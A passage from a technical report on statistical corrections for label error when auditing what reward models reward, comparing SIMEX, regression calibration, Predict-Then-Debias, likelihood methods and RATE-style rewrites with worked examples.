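The quadratic passes within 0.004 of all five points but misses the true value by 0.15, so a close fit over the simulated range is weak evidence that the extrapolation is right. *Simulation-Extrapolation* (Stefanski and Cook, 1993) explains that a quadratic bends equally everywhere, while the true curve usually bends more sharply as the noise approaches zero. Using a wider range of added noise increases the error. In the example, stopping at k = 1 instead of 2 would raise the quadratic's estimate to 0.88.

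The remaining bias grows quickly as labels get noisier. The quadratic recovers 0.97 of the true effect when reliability is 0.8, but only 0.63 when it is 0.4. In an earlier example, comparisons within pairs reduced reliability from 0.8 to 0.545, at which the quadratic would recover 0.79 of the true effect.

Quadratic extrapolation is still common. It is the default in the R package for SIMEX, and *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026), a blinded comparison of correction methods, uses it. Stefanski and Cook accept a little undercorrection because it keeps the estimate from varying too much between samples. That is reasonable for a medical study with a few hundred patients, but an audit the size of SEAL has very small standard errors, so the leftover bias can easily be the larger problem.

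In a linear regression with one noisy score, an auditor can derive that the rational curve is correct. SIMEX then gives the same answer as dividing 0.60 by the reliability, but requires much more computing.

### Flipping yes-or-no labels

An auditor can't add a little noise to a label that is either 0 or 1. The version of SIMEX that Küchenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre (2006) proposed in *A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression*, called MC-SIMEX, flips some of the labels instead. It starts from the misclassification matrix Π, which for the flattery labeler from the earlier examples is

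| | Truly flattering | Truly not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled flattering | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Labeled not flattering | 0.20 | 0.95 |

If the auditor treats the existing labels as the truth and flips them at these same rates, the new labels have the error rates of Π multiplied by itself, or Π². To add half as much error, the auditor uses Π^0.5, the matrix that gives Π when applied twice. In general, flipping with Π^k produces labels with the errors of Π^(1+k), and at k = −1 this is Π⁰, a matrix with no errors. Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre (2006), in *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX*, give a formula for these powers. With s = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

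chance of flipping a 1 to 0 = (1 − s^k) · (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − s)

chance of flipping a 0 to 1 = (1 − s^k) · (1 − specificity) / (1 − s)

For this labeler s is 0.75, so at k = 0.5 the auditor flips 10.7% of the positive labels and 2.7% of the negative ones. Refitting at the same five noise levels as before and extrapolating gives:

| Share of responses that flatter | Naive estimate (truth: 2) | Quadratic | Exponential |
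|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.53 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

For the rare feature, MC-SIMEX misses three-quarters of the effect even though the auditor knows the error rates exactly. When only 1% of responses contain flattery, false positives outnumber true positives unless the labeler is almost perfect. Cutting the labeler's error rates roughly in half would raise the estimate only to 0.50. Most of the rise to 2 happens at lower error rates still, where the simulation has no points. The two curves also agree closely, so comparing them wouldn't alert the auditor to the problem. A direct human check of the marked responses works far better here.

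Küchenhoff and colleagues tested both curves in simulated logistic regressions with 1,000 observations and a feature present in half of them. The labels had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and the true coefficient was 1. The naive estimate averaged 0.57, the quadratic gave 0.90 and the exponential gave 0.96. When they added a second, exactly measured variable that also had a true coefficient of 1, the better curve depended on the coefficient:

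| | Naive | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled feature (truth: 1) | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Exactly measured variable (truth: 1) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

An exponential curve falls toward zero as noise increases, which suits the mislabeled feature because its coefficient disappears once its labels are pure noise. The other variable's coefficient settles at a nonzero value, so an auditor correcting both a flattery coefficient and a length coefficient may need a different curve for each.

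As with regression calibration, a standard error that treats the labeler's error rates as exact is too small. In the same simulations, with 50 checked cases of each true class, this standard error averaged 0.23 for the exponential curve, while the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.27.

### Several noisy features

SIMEX can reduce the false effect that errors in one feature's labels create for another feature. In the earlier example, helpfulness had a true effect of 1 and length had none, but the audit's estimates were 0.53 and 0.24. Adding noise to the helpfulness label raises the length coefficient from 0.24 to 0.36 at k = 2. Extrapolating a quadratic fit back to zero labeling error gives 0.78 for helpfulness and 0.11 for length, so about half of the false preference for length remains.

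When several features have noisy labels, the auditor has to add noise to all of them, and that noise must be correlated as the real errors are. In the earlier example with helpfulness and honesty labels, the naive honesty coefficient was correctly zero when the errors had a correlation of 0.5. If the auditor adds *independent* noise to the two labels, the quadratic gives 0.90 for helpfulness and −0.13 for honesty, even though the reward model doesn't penalize honesty. The exact curve for that noise would be much further off, giving 1.91 and −1.09. With correlated noise, the quadratic gives 0.85 and zero.

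Statisticians have done little work on this problem. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) calls it unclear how closely the simulated noise must reproduce the correlations between errors. It also finds no ready-made SIMEX software for a study of pregnancy weight gain with up to 18 error-prone variables and an error-prone outcome. SEAL's 15 coefficients pose a similar problem. R Documentation's *Misclassification in models using MCSIMEX* describes software that accepts a separate matrix for each mislabeled feature, but separate matrices leave out correlations between the errors. Users can also supply their own function for generating errors, which could include these correlations if they had been measured in a validation sample.

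### An application to features rated by a language model

The published use of SIMEX closest to a reward-model audit is a study of research interviews. In *What Makes a Good Response?*, Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026) asked which qualities of an interviewee's answer predict that it will contribute to a study's findings. They had GPT-5.4 rate 16,940 answers from 14 research projects on seven characteristics, each from 1 to 3, and computed three more characteristics, such as length. GPT-5.4 also rated each answer's contribution to the findings, from 1 to 5, by comparing the answer with the published results.

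Clarity and average surprisal (how unexpected the words are), two characteristics that developers of AI interviewers often use, had no significant effect. To check whether label noise could have hidden an effect of either one, Ivey and colleagues ran SIMEX with normally distributed noise on the rated measures. They set the size of the noise from Krippendorff's alpha in a human check of 100 excerpts.

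| Characteristic, as rated by GPT-5.4 | Ordinary coefficient | After SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant to a research question | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Explains why something matters to the speaker | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gives specific detail | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Adds information beyond the question | 0.09 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Answers the question asked | 0.08 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Makes sense out of context | 0.03 | −0.01 (not significant) |
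| Clear | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

Relevance, the main predictor, stayed significant after the SIMEX correction and its coefficient grew by 43%, while three smaller effects lost significance. We would expect this if noise in the relevance ratings had shifted some of relevance's effect onto features that tend to accompany it. As another robustness check, Ivey and colleagues relabeled all the data with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with two reworded sets of prompts. The three effects that lost significance under SIMEX each did so in at least one of these reruns, and the four that stayed significant under SIMEX, including length, were significant in all of them.

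The corrected sizes are less certain than the ranking. Ratings on a three-point scale, like yes-or-no labels, can't have classical error. The errors also don't look independent. Among the 40 largest disagreements with human raters, ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which GPT-5.4 rated lower than people did on most measures. If it underrates both the features and the outcome for the same answers, the errors are differential, and adding random noise can't reproduce them. An audit of a reward model avoids part of this problem because its outcome is an exact score. But if the labeler and the reward model both score short replies too low, SIMEX makes the bias worse. In the earlier example of a feature with no effect, it would raise the false coefficient from 0.29 to 0.49, even with the correct extrapolation curve.

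### How large is the labeler's error?

To use SIMEX, an auditor needs to know how noisy the labels already are. If their reliability is 0.6 but the auditor assumes 0.7, even the correct extrapolation curve gives an estimate of 0.86 when the true value is 1. Assuming 0.5 gives 1.20.

With numerical scores and a validation sample, the auditor can use the variance of W − X, the gap between the automatic and reference scores, as the error variance in SIMEX. If the human coders also make random errors, this variance includes theirs, and SIMEX will overcorrect. Using an agreement statistic as the reliability can make SIMEX undercorrect. For numerical scores, Krippendorff's alpha between a labeler and a human equals the labeler's reliability only if both are equally noisy. If the human scores were exact, a labeler with a reliability of 0.6 would have an alpha of 0.75, and using that as the reliability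 would give a corrected effect of 0.80 when the true effect is 1.

Without human labels, we can estimate the error variance by running the labeler several times, provided it makes a new error on each run. *Bias Correction for Scalar-on-Density Regression Models* (2026) lists repeated measurements among the ways to estimate this variance, but a language model can make the same mistake every time. If it always mistakes a polite opening for flattery, rerunning it won't reveal the error.

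Suppose 0.60 of the label's variance comes from true differences, 0.35 from mistakes the labeler repeats, and 0.05 from variation between runs. Two runs will then have a correlation of 0.95. An auditor who treats this as the reliability will correct the estimate from 0.60 to 0.63, when the true value is 1. Averaging ten runs barely helps, because it removes most of the 0.05 and none of the 0.35. At temperature 0, the setting used for SEAL, the runs may agree perfectly. If they do, the estimated error is zero, so SIMEX adds no noise and returns the naive estimate.

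Comparing different labelers reveals more of the error, but shared mistakes still make the labels look too reliable. If two labelers each have a reliability of 0.6 and their errors correlate at 0.5, their labels will correlate at 0.8, and the corrected effect will be 0.75 times the true effect.

An algorithm's estimate of its own accuracy can also be wrong. Brøndum, Michaelsen and Bøgsted (2020), in *Regression on imperfect class labels derived by unsupervised clustering*, tested MC-SIMEX on simulated data that a clustering algorithm had sorted into two classes. They estimated the misclassification matrix from the fitted clusters, without any true labels. In a logistic regression with 1,000 observations and a true coefficient of 2, SIMEX reduced the average bias from −0.69 to −0.12 when the classes were equally common and the clustering model suited the data. When one class was four times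 as common as the other, an algorithm that favors equal-sized clusters produced a wrong matrix, and SIMEX reduced the bias only from −1.15 to −0.72. Regression calibration, using class probabilities from the clustering, left slightly less bias in both cases (−0.03 and −0.65).

### Is SIMEX worth using if reference labels exist?

TeBlunthuis and colleagues call SIMEX powerful and general but did not test it. They argue that it seems unnecessary once researchers have human annotations, because likelihood methods, which model the labeling errors directly, are easy to apply. They are right about ordinary audit regressions, because the validation sample an auditor uses to decide how much noise to add also supports regression calibration, which doesn't require guessing the shape of the extrapolation curve and accounts for correlated errors automatically.

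The argument is weaker when the model has no convenient formula. In *Simulation Extrapolation*, Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues recommend SIMEX for any problem in which a computer can simulate the process that produces the errors. *Does Timing Matter?* makes a similar case for computational models but warns that refitting them can take a lot of computation. The neural network that Verhoeven and colleagues used to study what reward models memorize is a good candidate. Someone could add errors to its GPT-4.1-nano labels, retrain the network and recalculate how much each feature contributes. If the contribution of chatbot identity rose as the labels got worse, that would support the hypothesis that label noise helped it rank first. The R package's default of four noise levels with 100 repetitions each would require training 400 networks, though a few repetitions might be enough to show the direction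 of the change.

SIMEX is also useful when an audit has no reference labels. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* points out that SIMEX and regression calibration can then use an assumed error variance. A naive estimate of 0.60 implies a true effect of 0.75 if the reliability is 0.8 and 1.20 if it is 0.5, so an auditor can report the range instead of choosing one value.

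The noise-adding step can be informative even without the extrapolation. Stefanski and Cook developed SIMEX partly to explore how measurement error affects an analysis, and the estimates at k = 1 and k = 2 show the effect of doubling and tripling the error variance. Anyone with SEAL's labels and rewards could flip some of the harmlessness and helpfulness labels at plausible rates and refit the regression, without any new requests to the labeler. If the apparent penalty on coherence grew as more labels were flipped, mislabeling of those two features would become a more plausible explanation for it.

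## Which corrections still work when errors follow the reward?

Regression calibration and SIMEX assume nondifferential error, so they can move an estimate further from the truth when a labeler's mistakes follow the reward. In the earlier example, the reward model ignores helpfulness, so the true effect is zero, but the labeler overrates responses that score highly for other reasons. Both methods assume that random error has shrunk the effect, so they raise the naive estimate from 0.29 to 0.49. With 500 checked responses out of 50,000, the 95% confidence interval from regression calibration would run from about 0.45 to 0.53.

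The auditor can avoid this mistake with a validation sample, because they have the exact reward of every checked response. They can either measure the bias on the checked responses and subtract it, or model how the labeler's errors depend on the reward.

Replacing automatic labels with human ones wherever human labels exist doesn't work. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that the remaining automatic labels can still bias the result. In the example, replacing 500 of the 50,000 labels would leave the estimate at 0.29.

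### Subtracting the measured bias

A linear regression chooses the coefficient b that leaves the residuals uncorrelated with the feature. If we measure rewards and features from their averages, this condition is

average of X · (r − bX) = 0

This is the regression's *estimating equation*. The auditor can't compute it for the whole dataset, because few responses have a reference label X. But they can compute it with the automatic label W for every response, and then add the average discrepancy between the two versions in the checked sample:

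average over all responses of W · (r − bW) + average over checked responses of [X · (r − bX) − W · (r − bW)] = 0

In the example, a typical validation sample would give:

| | Automatic labels, all responses | Discrepancy in checked responses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the reward | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0 |
| Variance of the feature | 1.67 | −0.67 | 1.00 |
| Coefficient (covariance / variance) | 0.29 | | 0 |

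The false effect disappears because the checked responses reveal the extra covariance with the reward. Regression calibration corrects only for the extra variance.

This correction works for any pattern of errors, provided the auditor draws the checked responses at random with known probabilities. If a response has probability π of being selected, the auditor multiplies its discrepancy by 1/π. Over many draws, the response enters the sample a fraction π of the time with weight 1/π, so its discrepancy counts once on average. Adding every discrepancy to the automatic-label equation turns it into the reference-label equation. This argument depends only on the random draw, which the auditor controls, not on how or why the labeler makes errors.

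Two methods published in 2023 use this idea. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL), named for its reliance on the sampling design. DSL trains a model to predict the reference label from the automatic label and other information, then uses the predictions in place of the automatic labels. It trains the model on some checked responses and applies it to others, so that overfitting doesn't distort the correction. A bad prediction model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in large samples.

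### Mislabeled features need a different formula

The 2023 version of DSL covers mislabeled *outcomes*, while an audit has mislabeled features. It replaces each label with

corrected label = prediction + (reference label − prediction) / π

for checked responses, and with the prediction alone for the others. Corrected labels can look absurd. If the model predicts 0.3 for a checked response that is truly flattering, and π is 0.01, the corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.01 = 70.3. But the errors average out, and a linear regression needs only averages of its outcome.

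The estimating equation also includes the square of a feature, and these errors don't average out when squared. Suppose helpfulness truly adds 1 point, its label has a reliability of 0.6 with random errors, and the auditor checks 1% of responses. If the auditor used W as the prediction and entered the corrected labels as the feature, the feature's variance would be about 67 instead of 1, and the estimated effect would be 0.015 points. The auditor has to correct the products in the estimating equation, as in the table above, and not the labels themselves.

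Most research on these methods also covers only outcomes. *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* (Gronsbell, Gao and McCaw, 2024) presents a correction that is at least as precise as using human labels alone, but only for predicted outcomes. DSL also works when the predictions are regressors, according to the lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science*, which cite a more general 2024 paper by the DSL researchers on using predicted variables.

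*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question most directly. It shows that PPI++, a later version of PPI, can fail when the predicted variable is a feature, because the function PPI++ minimizes may no longer have a single lowest point. In a linear audit, this happens if the corrected variance of the feature is negative, which can occur by chance in a small validation sample. The paper recommends correcting the coefficient after it is estimated, rather than correcting the equation used to estimate it.

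### Predict-Then-Debias

Kluger and colleagues call their method Predict-Then-Debias. The auditor runs the same regression three times:

1. On the unchecked responses, using automatic labels.
2. On the checked responses, using automatic labels.
3. On the checked responses, using reference labels.

The corrected estimate is

estimate 1 + (estimate 3 − estimate 2)

Suppose the three estimates in the helpfulness example are 0.29, 0.33 and 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.29 + (0.05 − 0.33) = 0.01. The reference labels alone would have given 0.05 because, by chance, the helpful responses among those checked had slightly high rewards. The same chance variation made estimate 2 0.33 instead of 0.29, so subtracting estimate 2 removes most of its effect.

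If the labels are poor, the two checked estimates will have little in common, and subtracting one from the other adds noise. The auditor can therefore multiply estimates 1 and 2 by a weight ω. Any fixed weight leaves the large-sample answer unchanged, and a weight of zero ignores the automatic labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the same kind of weight for PPI. With the best weight,

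variance / variance with reference labels alone = 1 − (1 − share checked) · ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between estimates 2 and 3 across repeated samples. In the helpfulness example, ρ² is 0.54. Predict-Then-Debias lowers the standard error from 0.09 to 0.06, which is as good as checking about 1,070 responses instead of 500.

An audit with several features can use a matrix of weights, so that each corrected coefficient depends on all the naive ones. For SEAL's 15 coefficients, this would mean estimating 225 weights. Kluger and colleagues warn that so many weights can be unstable in small samples, and mostly use one per coefficient.

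The auditor gets a confidence interval by bootstrapping all three regressions together, using the selection weights if coders checked some kinds of response more often than others. If the auditor checks both responses in a pair, the bootstrap should redraw whole pairs, since treating the two as independent can make the interval too narrow.

Kluger and colleagues tested the method in seven experiments on real data, six of which had mislabeled features. In the experiment most like an audit, they regressed income on age and disability using census records for 200,227 Californians. As in an audit, the outcome came from the data and the error was in a yes-or-no feature. Each of 500 simulations used 6,000 people, with recorded disability status for about 1,000 of them and a model's predictions for the rest. Across the seven experiments, the method's 90% confidence intervals contained the true value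 about 90% of the time or slightly more, and were consistently narrower than intervals from the accurately measured data alone. Some naive estimates were off by a third or more, and often not toward zero.

### What the protection costs

If the errors are in fact nondifferential, Predict-Then-Debias is less precise than regression calibration. The table gives standard errors for the earlier audit of 50,000 responses, 10% of them flattering, in which coders check 500 at random:

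| True effect of flattery | Reference labels alone | Predict-Then-Debias | Regression calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Predict-Then-Debias's protection against errors that follow the reward adds little to the standard error when the effect is large, but makes it about five times as large as regression calibration's when the effect is near zero. Regression calibration uses the checked sample only to estimate how often the labels are right, and a 10% error in that estimate hardly matters when the effect is small. Predict-Then-Debias also has to estimate how the labeling errors relate to the rewards, and the rewards are noisy with 500 responses. To get a standard error of 0.1 for a small effect with Predict-Then-Debias, the auditor would need to check about 2,500 responses, compared with 4,400 using reference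 labels alone.

Small effects are the easiest for differential error to produce falsely, and they are also where the narrow interval from regression calibration is tempting. In the helpfulness example, a correlation of only 0.1 between the labeling errors and the unexplained reward would produce a false effect of 0.16 after calibration. A test on 200 checked responses would usually miss that correlation.

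### Modeling the labeler's mistakes

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose another solution, maximum-likelihood adjustment. It combines three models: the audit regression itself, an *error model* for the automatic label given the true label, the reward and the other features, and an *exposure model* for how common the feature is given the other features. With Z for the other features, the contribution of a checked response to the likelihood is

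P(r | X, Z) · P(W | X, r, Z) · P(X | Z)

X is unknown for an unchecked response, so the response contributes the sum of this product for X = 1 and for X = 0. A computer then finds the coefficients that make all the observed rewards and labels most probable.

The method can handle differential error because its error model can include the reward. In an earlier example, flattery had no effect on reward, but the 45 responses that the labeler wrongly marked as flattering were polished and scored one point higher than unmarked ones. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 around their averages, a marked response that scores 3 points above the unmarked average has a 50% chance of being flattering, and one that scores 3 points below has an 80% chance. Regression calibration assigns 64% to both, and it raises the false effect from the naive 0.39 to 0.39 / 0.617 = 0.63.

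An auditor who adds the reward to the equation that predicts the reference label, hoping to fix regression calibration, introduces a new bias. The predictions vary less than the true values but keep all of their covariance with the reward. In the helpfulness example, the estimate would be 1.66 when the true effect is 1. *Multiple imputation* avoids this bias by adding random variation back. It fills in each missing reference label with a random draw from its predicted distribution, repeats this to create many complete datasets, and averages the resulting estimates.

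TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with a mislabeled yes-or-no feature, a second feature measured exactly, and a numerical outcome. Each dataset had 1,000 to 10,000 observations, of which 100 to 400 had human annotations. The labelers were right 72–74% of the time.

| Method | Random errors | Errors related to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations alone | Unbiased but less precise | Unbiased but less precise |
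| GMM calibration | Accurate | Almost as biased as the naive estimate when annotations are few |
| Pseudo-likelihood | Biased when annotations are a small share of the data | Biased |
| Multiple imputation | Accurate, but gains less from extra data | Accurate, but less precise than maximum likelihood |
| Maximum-likelihood adjustment | Accurate | Accurate |

GMM calibration is Fong and Tyler's version of regression calibration. It combines the calibrated estimate with one from the human annotations alone, so it improves as the share of annotated data grows. The pseudo-likelihood method uses only summary error rates, such as PPV and NPV, so it can't detect that the errors follow the outcome. It also treats those rates as exact, which makes its estimates look too precise.

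Multiple imputation may not work this well everywhere. Kluger and colleagues cite experiments in which its 95% intervals contained the true value less than 80% of the time in some cases. They object that the method relies on a model for the missing values, whereas the design-based methods rely on the random draw.

Maximum-likelihood adjustment has the same weakness. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues repeated the simulation with a misspecified error model, the coefficient on the mislabeled feature stayed close to its true value, but the coefficient on the exactly measured feature was clearly biased. In an audit, this bias could appear as a false preference for length. The method also became biased when errors followed the outcome and the outcome was far from normally distributed, although modeling the outcome with a better-fitting distribution can fix that. An auditor should therefore check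 the distribution of the regression's residuals before using the method.

The method also becomes harder to use as the number of features grows. With one mislabeled yes-or-no feature, the likelihood adds up two possibilities for each unchecked response. With 15, it adds up 32,768, and the auditor has to model how all the features occur together. The method is more practical for auditing one or two features. TeBlunthuis and colleagues corrected a single feature, toxicity, in their demonstration on the news-site comments, and they used 10,000 human annotations, far more than most auditors could afford.

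### How the methods perform on real text

In the available tests on real text, the labeled variable is the outcome, so the tests show how the corrections behave with language-model labels but don't measure their precision in an audit. The original DSL paper estimated how common various categories were in 17 datasets, using an older language model and 100 expert labels. On misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, DSL reduced the typical error from 5.0 percentage points with expert labels alone to 4.3. On toxicity, where the model was right only 57% of the time, DSL reduced it from 5.0 to 4.9. In both cases, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the uncorrected labels almost never did.

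Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, a paper at the language-processing conference EMNLP, compared DSL with PPI. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Documents | Label to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 11,914 | Positive or negative |
| British newspaper articles | 10,000 | *The Guardian* or *The Sun* |
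| Online biographies | 10,000 | Gender |
| German tweets | A balanced subset of 5,676 | Offensive or not |

The automatic labels came from Phi-4, DeepSeek v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and BERT, an older model that the researchers trained on the expert labels. For each dataset, they fitted a logistic regression of the label on four features that can be measured exactly, such as text length. They varied the number of expert labels from 200 upward, because the corrections became unstable with fewer, and repeated each setting 250 times. The goal was to get as close as possible to the coefficients from expert labels on every document.

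On average, PPI had a lower error than the expert labels alone at every sample size, and DSL had a lower error still at almost every size. But on the newspaper articles, DSL did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone at every size, so the method that does best on average can be a poor choice for a particular dataset. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out several explanations and suspect that DSL's weights make it unstable. They didn't test Predict-Then-Debias.

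### Probabilities instead of yes or no

Auditors can also improve precision by asking the labeler for a probability. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B give the probability of each category for news sentences, social media comments and reports of protests. They then compared regressions using the full probabilities with regressions using only the most likely category. Both the probabilities and the top category came from the same reply, so the regressions differed only in how much of that information they used.

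The probabilities gave more accurate coefficients than the yes-or-no output in all nine combinations of model and dataset when a human correction was applied, but in only five without one. They reduced the error by 3–21% with a PPI-style correction and by 1–4% with a DSL-style one. DSL probably gained less because its prediction model had already learned from the human labels how to use the yes-or-no output.

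The PPI-style correction in these tests had no tuning weight, and it sometimes gave a larger error than human labels alone. On the protest reports, the error with corrected hard labels was slightly larger for all three models (5.21–5.40 percentage points, compared with 5.19), while corrected probabilities lowered it to 4.38–4.53. On the social media comments, two of the three models did worse than human labels alone even with corrected probabilities.

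In an audit, the labels are features, and Wang and Li didn't test that case. But Predict-Then-Debias can use probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, and they don't have to be well calibrated. In the flattery example, the squared correlation between the automatic and reference labels is 0.46. If probabilities raised it to 0.60, the standard error for a zero effect would fall from 0.22 to 0.19. The gain is modest, but asking for probabilities adds little to the cost of labeling. SEAL's labeler returned only true or false for most features, so an auditor would have to relabel the data to get probabilities.

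### Choosing a method

TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise researchers to analyze the human-coded data alone before correcting anything, and an audit should begin the same way. In the flattery example, 500 reference labels and a true effect of 2 would typically give an interval of about 1.4 to 2.6. This is enough to establish that the reward model favors flattery, and it needs no assumption about the labeler. If the interval is too wide, the automatic labels are worth adding. Ludwig and colleagues say such labels can amplify a validation sample but not replace it. If the automatic labels are barely related to the reference labels, they add little, and the validation sample alone is the better choice.

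If the automatic labels help, Predict-Then-Debias is the safest default for an audit with several features. Regression calibration is useful as a comparison. If the two estimates differ by much more than their uncertainty can explain, the errors are probably differential and the auditor should discard the calibrated estimate. If they agree, the auditor can report both. The main interval should still come from Predict-Then-Debias, unless the test for differential error was precise enough to rule out a bias that matters.

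All of these corrections estimate the coefficient that the reference labels would give, so they don't correct the coders' mistakes in those labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends DSL to address these mistakes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* corrects for mislabeled features without reference labels, but its method requires at least three sets of imperfect labels.

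| What the auditor has | What the auditor must assume | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn reference labels that already give a narrow enough interval | Nothing about the labeler | Regression on the reference labels alone |
| A few hundred or more reference labels, drawn with known probabilities | Nothing about the labeler | Predict-Then-Debias |
| The same sample, and only one or two mislabeled yes-or-no features | A correct model of the labeler's errors | Maximum-likelihood adjustment, compared with Predict-Then-Debias |
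| The same sample, and a test that rules out any differential error large enough to matter | Nondifferential error | Regression calibration |
| Only the labeler's error rates, for a single feature | Nondifferential error, and rates that apply to this dataset | Misclassification correction |
| No reference labels, but three or more labelers | Labelers that don't share mistakes | *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* |
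| No reference labels and one labeler | Nondifferential error of a size the auditor guesses | SIMEX or regression calibration, reported for a range of guesses |

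## Does rewriting responses avoid the problem?

An auditor can also test what a reward model rewards by changing one feature of a response and comparing the scores of the two versions. If the auditor adds flattery to a response, they know which version flatters without asking a labeler. If nothing else changed, the flattery must have caused any difference in reward.

A script can make some of these edits exactly. For example, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favors responses with redundant spacing, which a script can add without changing the words. The model also often favors hallucinated content, which takes judgment to add. For features like hallucination or flattery, auditors have a language model rewrite the response. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect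 single-feature edits of text intractable and treats such rewrites as approximations.

### Why RATE rewrites twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, designed a method for rewrites that change more than they should:

1. Start with responses labeled as having the feature or not.
2. Have a language model (GPT-4o in their tests) rewrite each response into the opposite state and change nothing else.
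3. Have it rewrite the result back into the original state.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it. Ignore the original's score.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

They tested RATE on a feature that should have no effect, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They inserted typos only into the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos and also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites, which RATE uses, is zero. As the researchers inserted more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while RATE's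 stayed near zero.

The second rewrite also matters for ordinary features. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a question-and-answer dataset, along with GPT-4o's longer or shorter rewrites and scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The original answers score between 0.08 and 0.14. The longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its rewrite, by 0.019 on average. It scores higher in five of the eight comparisons between the two rewrites, by 0.002 on average. Eight answers are too few to estimate an effect, but in these eight, most of the apparent reward for length came from other changes that GPT-4o made.

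### When the side effects cancel

If we write each version's reward as a base, plus β if the feature is present, plus the side effects of rewriting, then

reward with feature − reward without = β + (side effects in one version − side effects in the other)

The bracketed term averages zero if side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, which is the first of RATE's two assumptions. For example, GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it changes the opening letter, so that side effect cancels. The second assumption is that the side effects add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. If they don't, RATE measures the feature's effect in text that GPT-4o has cleaned up, which may differ from its effect in the original responses.

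Some side effects do depend on the direction of the rewrite, and a second rewrite can't cancel them. One answer in the hh-rlhf examples listed what a criminal justice degree is "able to" provide. When asked for negative sentiment, GPT-4o changed this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When asked for positive sentiment again, it restored the meaning, and the score rose to 0.109. RATE counts the whole difference as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version also makes a different factual claim.

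Side effects can also accumulate. Suppose each pass through GPT-4o adds some polish, so that the second rewrite scores δ more than the first for reasons unrelated to the feature. The second rewrite has the feature only if the original did, so RATE overstates the effect by δ for responses that originally had the feature and understates it by δ for the rest. These errors cancel in the overall average if half the responses have the feature, but if only 10% do, the average is too low by 0.8δ. An auditor can avoid this bias by giving the two groups equal weight, provided the true effect is the same in both.

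In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) instead adjust for side effects statistically. They vary a feature by steering a language model's internal representations, then adjust the estimate for other content in the text, because they find that unadjusted estimates are significantly biased.

### How RATE's estimates differ from simple ones

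Reber and colleagues compared RATE with what they call the naive method, which takes the difference in average reward between responses with and without the feature. Across several of the top open reward models of the time, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was designed to fix biases in an earlier model, including one toward length. By RATE's estimates, it improved less on length than it first appeared to, and the fix may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

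The gap doesn't measure the error in an audit regression, because the naive method here holds nothing constant. SEAL's regression compares responses to the same prompt and controls for 14 other labels, so it should remove part of the gap. Faulty rewrites could also explain some of the gap. If GPT-4o often failed to make a response more or less helpful, RATE's estimate of the helpfulness effect would be too small. If its sentiment rewrites often changed the facts too, the estimated sentiment effect would be too large.

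### A failed rewrite is a label error

In an experiment, the instruction to the rewriter acts as the label. The auditor treats a version as flattering because they asked for flattery, and that label is wrong if the rewriter didn't deliver. If a share s of the rewrites succeed and the others change nothing,

average difference = s · β + (1 − s) · 0 = s · β

A rewriter that succeeds 75% of the time therefore turns a true effect of 2 points into a measured effect of 1.5. More generally, the true effect is multiplied by the share of versions meant to flatter that do, minus the share of versions meant not to flatter that still do. This is PPV + NPV − 1, the attenuation factor for yes-or-no labels, with the instruction given to the rewriter used as the label.

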